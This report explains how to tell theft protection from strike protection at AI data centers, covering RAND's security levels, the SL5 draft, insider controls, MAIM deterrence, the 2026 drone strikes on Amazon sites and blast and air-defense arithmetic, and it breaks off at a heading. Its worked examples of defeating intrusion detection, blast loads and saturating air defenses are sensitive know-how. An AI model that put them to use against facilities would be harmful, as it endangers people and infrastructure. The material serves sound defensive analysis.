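# Telling theft protection from strike protection at AI data centers

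## Theft, attack and why outsiders want to tell the protections apart

An AI data center houses the chips on which developers train and run AI models, along with the power and cooling those chips need. Its owner has to consider two kinds of attacker. A thief wants to take chips, secrets or, above all, the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A striker wants to stop the site from working and may use drones, missiles or bombs. In this report, theft protection means measures that mainly stop intruders and insiders from taking things, while strike protection means measures that mainly keep a site, or the work done there, going after an attack.

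This distinction matters to more than engineers and insurers because some strategists believe that rival states restrain each other's AI projects by being able to sabotage them. On that view, making a site too well protected for rivals to disable may look like preparation for a breakout, a state's attempt to reach a decisive AI lead before anyone can stop it. Protection against theft looks much less alarming. So it matters whether an outsider using satellite images, permits and purchase records can tell which kind of protection an owner has bought.

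### The parts of an AI data center

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of AI data centers from public evidence, counts neighboring buildings that run AI chips as one data center if their hardware has the same owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, the buildings must be less than 10 kilometers apart. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as Seattle, $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, and a few thousand construction workers over about two years.

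The chips sit in racks in the data hall. A standard Nvidia rack is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 AI processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The equipment in a hall of such racks accounts for most of the site's cost.

The weights are stored on the same premises. RAND (2024), in the study that introduced the field's scale of security levels, estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. That much data is hard to send over a network unnoticed, which RAND counts as an advantage for the defender, but the drives that hold it can fit in a bag. The weights are also loaded into the chips' own memory while the model runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defense against the most capable states, would therefore confine every system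 with direct access to the most sensitive weights to isolated enclaves, each inside a single physical facility.

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the chain of equipment that brings power to the hall. A transformer steps the grid supply down, typically to 480 volts. If the supply suddenly fails, an uninterruptible power supply, essentially batteries with converters on either side, provides power until backup generators take over within seconds. Plans for one of the data centers in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 diesel generators. Some owners also build gas plants next door, and the Abilene site will run on one at first, then draw more heavily on the grid.

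Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that carries it to the outside air or water is called heat rejection equipment. Coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up their heat and passes it to a separate water circuit, which carries it out of the hall to a chiller. The chiller works like a refrigerator. It releases the heat either by blowing air over its own coils or by sending it to a cooling tower, where evaporating water carries it away. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes this equipment as typically centralized, so that many racks depend on the same chillers, towers and pumps. It also has to stand outdoors. Satellite images of Abilene show it as rows of dark machinery along pale buildings, and Epoch AI concludes that a building beside a group of giant chillers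 is probably a data center.

Almost everything a thief wants is in the storage and racks inside the data hall, but much of what an attacker could usefully break is outside it, because the chips stop when they lose power or cooling, even if the hall is undamaged.

### A copy or a standstill

A thief succeeds as soon as a copy of the weights exists somewhere else. RAND used figures for the models of the time to explain why theft is attractive. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who already had the weights would need only the model's architecture, which is easier to steal, and enough computing power to run the model. Running it would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The victim's site keeps running as before, which suits the thief because an owner who doesn't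 notice the theft won't respond to it. The owner loses exclusive use of the model and can't restore it by repairing anything.

Thieves can target the techniques and know-how that make models better, as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to this knowledge, which is not held in a single file that can be locked up. A few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation may be enough to reveal a technique, so a thief may have no reason to go near a data center.

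It is hard to establish how often such theft happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, though RAND had already counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that leaked permanently. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weakly reassuring, because a competent thief leaves the site unchanged.

A successful strike, by contrast, shuts the site down, and everyone knows it. The attacker need not have entered, stolen a badge or learned which rack does what. Money and time can also repair the damage. If the owner keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere, the model survives the destruction of every chip that ran it, and the strike causes a delay whose length depends on how fast the owner can rebuild or move the work.

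Security engineers call theft an attack on confidentiality and stopping the site an attack on availability. RAND's study covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights but not availability, so a site's rank on its scale does not measure how well the site would withstand missiles. Thiergart and colleagues cover both kinds of attack. They observe that states have strong incentives to acquire the most advanced AI capabilities or to keep rivals from acquiring them. In their scheme, which subset of the US government's construction standards for secret facilities applies depends on whether the owner is worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also about sabotage.

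Covert sabotage is hard to classify as either theft or strike. An employee who corrupts a training run without stealing or blowing up anything has the same goal as someone who launches a strike, but he has to get past the guards, vetting and access rules that the owner set up to stop thieves.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) describes a form of deterrence that it argues already exists between the leading AI powers, and names it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, may dominate all others if it keeps control of the system, and will endanger everyone if it loses control. In the paper's account, a rival that sees either outcome coming will try to disable the project. It can escalate from espionage to covert sabotage,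 open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Because each state can expect this from any rival that finds its project intolerable, each has reason not to seek dominance. The paper compares this to the nuclear standoff, in which no power dared to seek a monopoly.

A threat to disable a project restrains its owner only while the project is vulnerable, so the proposal treats strike protection as a delicate matter. Its precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that nobody will fortify large data centers. They do not expect fortification to be worthwhile, because they estimate that burying a site makes construction take three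 to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. But they fear that a rival could conclude from mere rumors of hardening that a bid for dominance had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put the inference more sharply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of AI deterrence. They wrote that if a state hardens its project while it disregards demands for transparency and a series of milder interventions, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Their claim is about hardening after warnings, and other strategists dispute how far hardening in any setting points to a breakout.

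*Superintelligence Strategy* is more favorable to theft protection, up to a point. Once someone publishes the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, nobody can retrieve them, and no superpower benefits if terrorists get them. The paper therefore asks companies to protect weights from well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but not from the most capable states. It argues that keeping those states out would take years, drive away foreign researchers whom American companies depend on, and raise the risk of escalation.

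MAIM is compatible with theft protection against terrorists, but not with every degree of it. Its example escalation ladder includes the theft of model weights among the covert measures, well below a missile strike. Under the proposal, covert interference is preferable to bombing, and strong defenses against insiders and hackers would obstruct that interference. A state that blocked all spying at its sites would leave its rivals with the more overt options.

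### Jervis's question

The worry that one side's protection threatens another is much older than AI. In his classic paper *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis started from the observation that many of the measures that make a state safer make other states less safe. This need not happen within a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. But a navy large enough to guard a state's own shipping is also large enough to threaten another state's coast.

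Jervis argued that the severity of the problem depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether observers can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If observers can tell them apart, peaceful states recognize each other, aggressors reveal themselves by the weapons they buy, and governments can agree to ban offensive weapons. He called the situation doubly dangerous when the postures look alike and attack has the advantage, because even a state that wants only to be left alone has to arm like an aggressor.

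Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars disagreed about whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that many cases were clear even if no one could draw an exact line. Jervis leaned toward Simon's view. His clearest examples of defensive equipment were fortifications, which can shelter an army but cannot occupy territory.

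By that test, a data center's locked vestibule and concrete roof are both defensive, because they are fixed in place and can't be used to invade anyone. The test therefore doesn't help supporters of MAIM, who worry about telling defenses against theft from defenses against attack.

Jervis recognized that defenses could threaten other states. Nuclear deterrence restrains each side by leaving its cities open to attack, so a state that shielded its own cities would be free to threaten others. He called this a "reversal of common sense" because, in the context of deterrence, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense." For this reason, some arms controllers of the period opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile fields, where they protected the ability to retaliate. Jervis classed the hardening of missile sites as purely defensive because it doesn't make a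 first strike easier.

An AI data center could fit either side of that comparison, or both at once. Under MAIM it resembles the city, because rivals hold it at risk, and a roof that protects it from a strike removes their leverage. A government that runs its hospitals, banks or air defenses on the same chips will see it more as a missile silo, because the country needs it to keep functioning after an attack. The nuclear case was easier because cities and silos were easy to tell apart.

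Passive structures do not always indicate peaceful purposes. Hitler built a line of forts, as France did with the Maginot Line, but his served an offensive plan. According to Churchill, whose account Jervis repeats, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer enter, the countries of Central Europe would begin to see their foreign policies very differently. Scholars still disagree about how much military posture reveals. According to the journal article *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, offensive realists hold that states cannot know each other's motives, while defensive realists hold that a state can reveal its own by changing its posture.

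### Indicators and the three questions they raise

An indicator is an observable feature that someone uses as evidence for what a site's protection is meant to stop. Outsiders already study data centers from a distance for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts combine commercial satellite images with permits and company disclosures, then apply models to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and cost. Physics helps them because the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove the building's heat. No similar physical constraint links a concrete roof to the reason it was built.

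Much confusion comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is what a feature does and whom it protects against. The second is whether an outsider could detect it, and from what kind of record. The third is what an outsider can conclude about the owner's plans from the feature's presence.

A protection that gives a clear answer to one of these questions can give a poor answer to another. Thiergart and colleagues require metal shielding around rooms with access to protected weights, to stop spies from picking up stray electronic signals. The shielding is clearly meant to prevent theft, but it is part of the walls, so satellite images won't show it. Rows of diesel generators are easy to count and would help a site keep running through an attack on the grid, but they are almost no evidence of the operator's plans, because data centers keep backup power for ordinary outages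 anyway.

Outsiders can see exactly where a data center is and still draw the wrong conclusion about why it was built there. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would spare the population. A remote site might therefore suggest that a government expects an attack. Epoch AI offers a more ordinary explanation, that companies in the United States build where natural gas is abundant and regulations are light, and that distance from users hardly matters for most AI work.

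Jervis wrote that states were likewise more alarmed by a rival's railways and roads when these had no commercial value, because only a military reason could then explain them. Observers can apply the same test to protection at data centers, but the result can change even if the building doesn't. A roof built to stop drones had few commercial explanations until the 2026 attacks on Amazon's sites gave companies a business reason to build one.

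## Protection against intruders and insiders

A roof that stops drones does not stop someone from coming in through the door. To keep people out, owners surround the racks with rings of barriers and let fewer people through each one. The outermost ring is usually a fence with lights and cameras, which keeps casual trespassers away and gives guards a reason to challenge anyone inside it. Heavy gates and bollards stop vehicles from driving up to the building, which also helps against truck bombs. At the gatehouse, guards check visitors against a list and deliveries against an order.

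The building has few windows and doors, because servers don't need daylight and someone has to watch every door. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), operators are supplementing their fences and cameras with biometric checkpoints, which recognize a fingerprint or a face. Some have brought in robot guard dogs.

An access control vestibule, or mantrap, may stand just past the entrance. It is a small space between two doors that can't both be open at once, which stops people from slipping in behind a colleague. Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard for SL5, the highest security level, call for one at every entrance and exit of the rooms that hold protected weights.

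They call these rooms Red Zones and model them on the secure rooms where American officials handle closely held intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets out the construction rules for those rooms in its *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous enclosure, which builders have to keep intact wherever a pipe, cable or air duct passes through. The room has no windows unless a safety code requires one. The walls deaden sound so that nobody outside can overhear a conversation. Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the space inside.

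Equipment can leak secrets such as encryption keys through the stray signals that shielding is meant to block and through the pattern of its power use. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report based on input from 21 security experts, judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such eavesdropping. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from Red Zones, condition the power supply and put shielded cabinets around the racks with the most sensitive weights, inside an already shielded room. They propose cabinets that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, but haven't settled whether racks need that much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data center standards rarely recommend enough protection of this kind outside classified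 settings. Shielding can also keep out damaging pulses, so it doesn't prove that the owner is worried about spies.

Much of the protection inside a Red Zone consists of rules. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest clearance, including a supplier's technician, needs a cleared escort throughout the visit, and the company logs everything the visitor does. Guards at a high-security site may search people when they leave as well as when they enter, to catch anyone carrying out copied weights.

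### Detect, delay, respond

A fence or a steel door can only delay an intruder, and the delay is useful only if someone is on the way to stop him. Security engineers therefore plan around three functions: sensors detect the intruder, barriers delay him and guards respond. Only the delay after a sensor first detects him helps the guards, who stop him if that delay is longer than the time they need to arrive.

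Suppose a site has three barriers, and its guards arrive eight minutes after an alarm (all numbers here are invented). Each barrier has a sensor that either goes off as the intruder starts on that barrier or misses him completely. A miss by one sensor doesn't make a miss by another more likely.

| Barrier | Delay | Chance that its sensor detects him | Delay left if the first alarm comes here | Do the guards arrive in time? |
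|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 minute | 30% | 11 minutes | Yes |
| Building door | 4 minutes | 60% | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Vault door | 6 minutes | 90% | 6 minutes | No |

The intruder succeeds if both the fence sensor and the door sensor miss him. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 percent, so the site stops him 72 percent of the time. The vault door has the best sensor of the three, but its alarm comes two minutes too late to stop him.

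If the owner thickens the fence so that it takes five minutes to get through instead of one, the site still stops the intruder 72 percent of the time. The guards already had enough time when the fence sensor detected him, and when it misses him, the four extra minutes pass before anyone knows he is there. A better fence sensor, with an 80 percent chance of detecting him, would raise the figure to 92 percent.

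A stronger vault door would do even more. If it takes nine minutes to get through instead of six, the guards can arrive in time after the vault alarm, and the intruder succeeds only if all three sensors miss him. The chance of stopping him rises to about 97 percent. Guards who arrive in five minutes would achieve the same result with the old door. But if the vault door has no sensor, the extra three minutes leave the chance at 72 percent.

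In practice, a barrier without a sensor, such as a thick wall, still adds a little protection, because it may deter an intruder, or a patrol may happen to pass while he is working through it. Designers also have to repeat the calculation for every route into the building, because the site is only as well protected as the weakest one.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adopts the government's response times for secure rooms. Guards have five minutes to answer an alarm if sensitive material is lying open in the room, and fifteen if it is locked in an approved container, because the container is one more barrier. Weights in use are spread across running chips, which seems closer to the open case. An owner who applied the five-minute limit would probably need guards on the site or very close to it.

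The time available to guards also depends on what the intruder wants. A saboteur has succeeded once he damages the equipment, so guards have to reach him before then. A thief on foot still has to leave with what he took, and every locked door and search on the way out gives the guards another chance to catch him. Exit searches are therefore among the clearest examples of theft protection. Fences, sensors and guards are almost useless against a missile, because it leaves no time to respond.

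### When the intruder has a badge

An employee whose badge opens all three doors sets off no alarm and meets almost no delay, even if the walls are thicker and the guards are faster. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government. That figure combines internal and external threats, so it doesn't show how many respondents were worried about insiders.

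One remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests easing this conflict by having staff use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, so researchers can still work with the model every day.

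Companies can also find out more about the people they let in. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting all jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone would complete a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and for the two highest levels vetters would also interview the applicant and people who know them. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in the more sensitive jobs would report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions on what they do after they leave the company.

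The draft concedes that a private company is limited in what it can learn about its staff and may need the government's help. But companies cannot easily adopt government methods. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the task force behind the draft, argued in her talk *Security* that official clearances take too long for AI companies, that many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and that the strict separation of teams common in secret programs would reduce productivity too much.

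People with badges can enter a room without setting off intruder detection. The two-person rule restores detection there because each person can see what the other is doing. Thiergart and colleagues extend the rule to software, where sensitive operations on the weights would need approval from two people. The system could split the secret that authorizes these operations so that neither person holds all of it.

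Some insider controls work on the data instead of the person. The most unusual is hardware that caps how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. With invented numbers again, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to leave through a connection capped at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues want a cap low enough that stealing the weights over the network would take unacceptably long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The cap could therefore work without an alarm, unlike the unwatched fence, which added only a few minutes. The draft does not set a figure for the cap, and the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results that staff legitimately need to send out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and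 badly disrupt work.

Techniques and know-how are too small for their size to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to attack them and proposed a separate scale of five security levels. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart gave the example of a security failure in which a Google engineer walked out of the front door with more than 500 documents on chip design. A data rate cap would have done little to stop this theft.

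### RAND's five levels

A site reaches a given level on RAND's scale if it can probably withstand all attackers up to a certain degree of skill and money. RAND lists the measures that experts think each level requires, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the site should withstand | Main physical and insider measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's ordinary data center with guards; a record of who used the weights |
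| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guarded premises for authorized people only; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | A site guarded or locked at all times; regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices; a program to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards and electronic monitoring; no personal devices near the weights; a hardware cap on outgoing data; some protection against leaking signals |
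| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision for everyone who enters; rigorous inspection of devices; a completely isolated network for storing weights |

RAND's SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, though RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a site at that level. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

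These lists record expert judgment, so a site can have every item on a list and still fail to stop the attacker the list was written for. The judgment is less certain at the higher levels. RAND found close agreement on SL1 and SL2, but opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks to help companies plan, not as a compliance standard.

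### What SL4 and SL5 ask of a building

Most of the change at SL4 is inside the computers. At the most critical points, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware to protect the weights, and it warns that replacing them may change how data centers are set up. It says little about walls or doors at this level. Later work on buildings has concentrated on SL5, where the assumed attacker is much stronger. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure.

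RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies that have prepared to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The 2026 draft therefore starts with construction, hardware and other things that companies have to plan years ahead. A company can't easily turn a finished data hall into a sealed and shielded vault, though it can introduce a new search policy in a week. IAPS agrees that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and sometimes impossible to add afterward.

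The draft doesn't settle whether the most sensitive systems need their own rack, room or building, or how fully separate Red Zones must be isolated from each other's power, cooling and fire suppression. These choices matter to outside observers because a separate building might appear in a satellite image, while a separate rack would not.

Much of the construction may take place away from the data center. Every place from which staff can reach the protected network has to be in a Red Zone, including a company's offices in a city such as San Francisco. Thiergart told an audience in 2025 that top engineers would refuse to move to the desert to work beside the machines. An observer who studied only the data center would miss the secure rooms where these engineers work instead.

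At SL5, the highest security level, theft protection can also slow a site's recovery. RAND says an SL5 operator should put security well ahead of keeping the system running. For example, it would ban connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose an urgent fault. The ban closes one route for stealing weights, but it could delay repairs after a breakdown or an attack. The SL5 draft also covers availability, so a company that followed it would have to reconcile security with availability.

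### What data centers do now

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few of the most advanced might have had some SL4 measures, and some companies were well behind. The estimate is more than a year old, and she called it informal because companies don't publish their levels. She also said some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops. This falls short of SL2, which allows weights only on servers, and perimeter security at a data center doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere.

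IAPS concluded that data centers under construction were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It expects companies to spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft falls on others, including competitors and the country. Nevo, who led the RAND study, similarly argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem. Outsiders also may not learn about security failures. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone.

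No security standard existed specifically for AI data centers when IAPS wrote its report, and official work on one is still incomplete. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), but it covers only the computing environment. It leaves the fence, the building, the staff and the systems that control power and cooling to a separate initiative. NIST (2026) put three further efforts on the agenda for a workshop on the subject: the SL5 work, a RAND standard for SL3 and a broader framework from its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

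Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that the companies that own data centers still decide how to physically protect them, and that the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new security rules. One owner may build an imposing fence because its insurer likes it, while another spends the same money on vetting staff. The sites' appearance is therefore a poor guide to which is harder to steal from.

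### How little of it shows

Most of the protections that an outsider can see are common ones. RAND lists guards even at SL1, its lowest security level, and fences, gatehouses and cameras are routine at commercial sites that have never held valuable model weights. Blank walls and few doors are also normal for data centers. At higher levels, some sites may need more guards or a different layout, since Thiergart and colleagues want their layers of protection to influence where a site is built and how its buildings are arranged. But a larger guard post or an extra inner fence could have many explanations.

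Most of the differences between an SL2 site and an SL5 site are indoors or in procedures. Vestibules, motion detectors and shielded cabinets are inside the building, so they may leave purchase records but won't appear in overhead photographs. The cap on outgoing data is network hardware. A company can tighten vetting, escorts, two-person rules and exit searches without changing the building. These procedures are also the ones that deal with insiders, whom the fence doesn't stop. The most important theft protection is therefore the hardest to see, and an ordinary-looking data center may be protected very well or hardly at all.

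Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its Red Zones, whereas a government secure room needs official accreditation. Outsiders therefore can't count on an official certificate, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a private one would provide meaningful assurance.

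## Protection against drones, missiles and bombs

In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking nearby. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, and its targets included Gulf states that host American bases. According to *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), the data centers had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, all meant to protect against intruders.

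Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division that runs the sites, reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that drones or missiles struck all three sites, but AWS attributed the Bahrain damage to a nearby strike. About a month later, an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

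The AWS sites provided general cloud computing, and none was a gigawatt site for training AI models. The damage to them is still useful evidence because AI data centers depend on the same kinds of building, power supply and cooling. Stronger roofs might have limited the structural damage but wouldn't have protected outdoor power equipment. Each protective measure also works against only some weapons.

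| Measure | How it protects | Weapons it helps against | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff | Barriers keep vehicles far from the building | Car and truck bombs | Anything that flies |
| Blast walls | Thick walls stop fragments and weaken blast from the side | Bombs on the ground, near misses | Weapons that come down behind the wall |
| Netting | Catches a drone or sets it off short of the roof | Small drones | Heavy drones, missiles, bombs |
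| Reinforced roof | Resists blast and fragments from above | Drones, some small missiles | Heavy or penetrating weapons |
| Burial | Puts soil or rock above the data halls | Drones, many missiles and bombs | Deep-penetrating weapons, damage to surface equipment |
| Jamming | Cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation | Drones that depend on radio signals | Weapons that navigate on their own |
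| Air defense | Destroys the weapon in flight | Drones and missiles, depending on the system | Attacks too large for the defense |
| Protected and spare power and cooling | Keep the site running after some equipment fails | Any weapon that does limited damage | Widespread damage |
| Duplicated sites | Other locations carry on the work | Any weapon | Attacks that reach every site |

These matches are approximate because a weapon's size matters as much as its type. According to the National Research Council's *Blast Effects on Buildings and People* (2003), protecting a building against every possible threat would be prohibitively expensive and is probably impossible. An owner therefore has to decide which attacks to prepare for.

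### Distance and blast

An explosion compresses the surrounding air into a shock wave, which weakens as it spreads. The simplest protection is therefore standoff, the distance between a possible explosion and the thing the owner wants to protect. To compare charges of different sizes at different distances, engineers calculate a scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance in meters, and W is the charge size in kilograms of TNT. Two explosions with the same Z produce roughly the same peak pressure, and a smaller Z means a higher pressure. The formula has a cube root because the energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance. A charge eight times as large produces the same peak pressure at twice the distance.

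Suppose a fence stops a truck 50 meters from a data hall, and the truck is carrying 1,000 kilograms of explosive. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so Z is 50 divided by 10, or 5. For a 50-kilogram charge 5 meters from the same hall, Z is about 1.4. The second charge is a twentieth the size of the first, but it puts a far heavier load on the nearest part of the wall.

A US government manual, the *Reference Manual to Mitigate Potential Terrorist Attacks Against Buildings*, gives pressures for a 227-kilogram charge. At 15 meters, where Z is about 2.5, the peak pressure on a wall facing the blast is 80 pounds per square inch (psi), more than five times normal air pressure. At 3 meters, a fifth of that distance, Z is about 0.5 and the pressure is 5,732 psi, about seventy times higher. By these figures, the truck bomb at the fence would put less than 80 psi on the wall, and the smaller charge would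 put considerably more.

The load on a wall depends on both the peak pressure and the impulse, which also reflects how long the pressure lasts. The manual compares peak pressure to a punch and impulse to a push. At the same Z, the pressure from a larger charge lasts longer. A distant explosion presses on a wall fairly evenly, while a close one tends to break through in one place. Designers who worry about close explosions want a frame that can transfer its load to other columns if one fails.

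The manual's advice on site layout is mostly about keeping threats at a distance. It recommends few vehicle entrances, parking away from the building, no road that runs straight at a wall, and as much space as possible between the building and the site boundary. It also suggests screening visitors in a separate building at the perimeter, so that a bomb in a bag goes off there and not in the main building.

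Many data centers already take precautions against bombs. John Bekisz, a security consultant interviewed in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), said owners had long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives. They install vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. He said missile attacks had not been the top priority.

Fences and barriers don't stop a drone, which can fly over them and explode against the roof. The 50 meters that protected the hall from the truck don't help here, because R is now the distance from the drone to the building.

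### Cover from above

Overhead cover is a reinforced roof, earth, rock or netting that protects against weapons from above. Builders stretch netting, the lightest kind, over a frame some way above the roof, where it can catch a small drone or make it explode early.

Even a short gap between a net and the roof can help. If a drone carries 5 kilograms of explosive (an invented figure), Z is about 0.3 when it explodes half a meter above the roof and about 1.8 when a net stops it 3 meters up. The formula is only a rough guide at such short distances. The net doesn't stop fragments from the explosion, and a heavy drone can tear through it. A missile or bomb will.

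Air passes through netting, so a data center's owner can hang it over chillers and cooling towers without trapping their heat. A concrete slab in the same place would stop much heavier fragments but would block the airflow the equipment needs.

A slab is more practical over the data hall. It has to withstand the explosion without dropping pieces of its underside onto the racks. Some protective designs therefore use two layers, an upper one that sets off the weapon and a lower one that shields the room. The columns and foundations have to carry the weight, so a reinforced roof is much easier to include in a new building than to add to an existing one.

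Blast walls protect equipment from the side. Walls around a transformer or generator stop fragments from a near miss, and walls between two machines make it less likely that one explosion destroys both.

Denis Patrikeev, a consultant at the Russian firm iKS-Consulting, estimates that protective structures add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of an above-ground data center, according to Inc. Russia. The estimate doesn't specify the weapon the structures would have to stop, which could change the cost greatly.

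### Stopping the weapon on its way

Jamming can drown out the radio signals that some drones need from their operators or from navigation satellites. It doesn't affect a drone that navigates with a camera and stored images, or one connected to its operator by a fiber-optic cable. A jammed drone may still crash into something.

Air defense destroys weapons in flight with guns, missiles or interceptor drones. Systems that can shoot down a slow drone often can't stop a ballistic missile, and those that can stop a missile are expensive to use on drones. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by Kahn, said that building more data centers in the Middle East might mean putting missile defense on them.

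A company can't easily provide this protection for itself. In the United States, for example, the law generally bars private firms from jamming radio signals. Governments own most air defenses and decide what they cover. Jesse Marks, whose argument Jones summarizes, thinks Gulf governments should protect data centers as they already protect oil refineries and desalination plants. In his view, data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than those facilities, and their safety depends on whether existing defenses cover them.

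The area to defend can be very large. The original plan for the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi covered ten square miles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A data center's location can partly make up for its size. The Modern War Institute notes that most data centers serving the United States and China will be inside those countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

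Even good air defenses let some weapons through. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others. If 20 drones arrive, it has only about a 12 percent chance of stopping them all, and on average two get through. If the chance per drone is 99 percent, the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82 percent. An owner who relies on air defense therefore still needs a building that can withstand a few hits.

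### Keeping the power, cooling and water under control

Kahn lists cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines among the exposed equipment outside the server halls. Owners can protect some of it by splitting it into separate groups with walls between them, and by burying cables and fuel tanks. Keeping spare parts also shortens repairs, since a large transformer can take a long time to arrive.

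Data centers have spare equipment, or redundancy, in case something breaks. But designers of ordinary redundancy assume that machines fail one at a time. A spare chiller can take over when a pump wears out in the main one, but if the two sit side by side, an explosion may destroy both. AWS says its data centers have redundant power, water and network connections, yet the March strikes disrupted their power.

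Given the water damage at the AWS sites, another precaution is to use walls and floors to divide a building into fire compartments, each with its own drainage. This can keep fire and water out of the remaining halls. It costs little compared with a bombproof roof and also helps in an ordinary fire.

Heat rejection equipment is the hardest part to enclose because chillers and cooling towers have to exchange heat with the outside for as long as the chips are running. This also limits what can be buried. Generators need air too, but they may run for only a few hours a year.

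### Why heat limits burial

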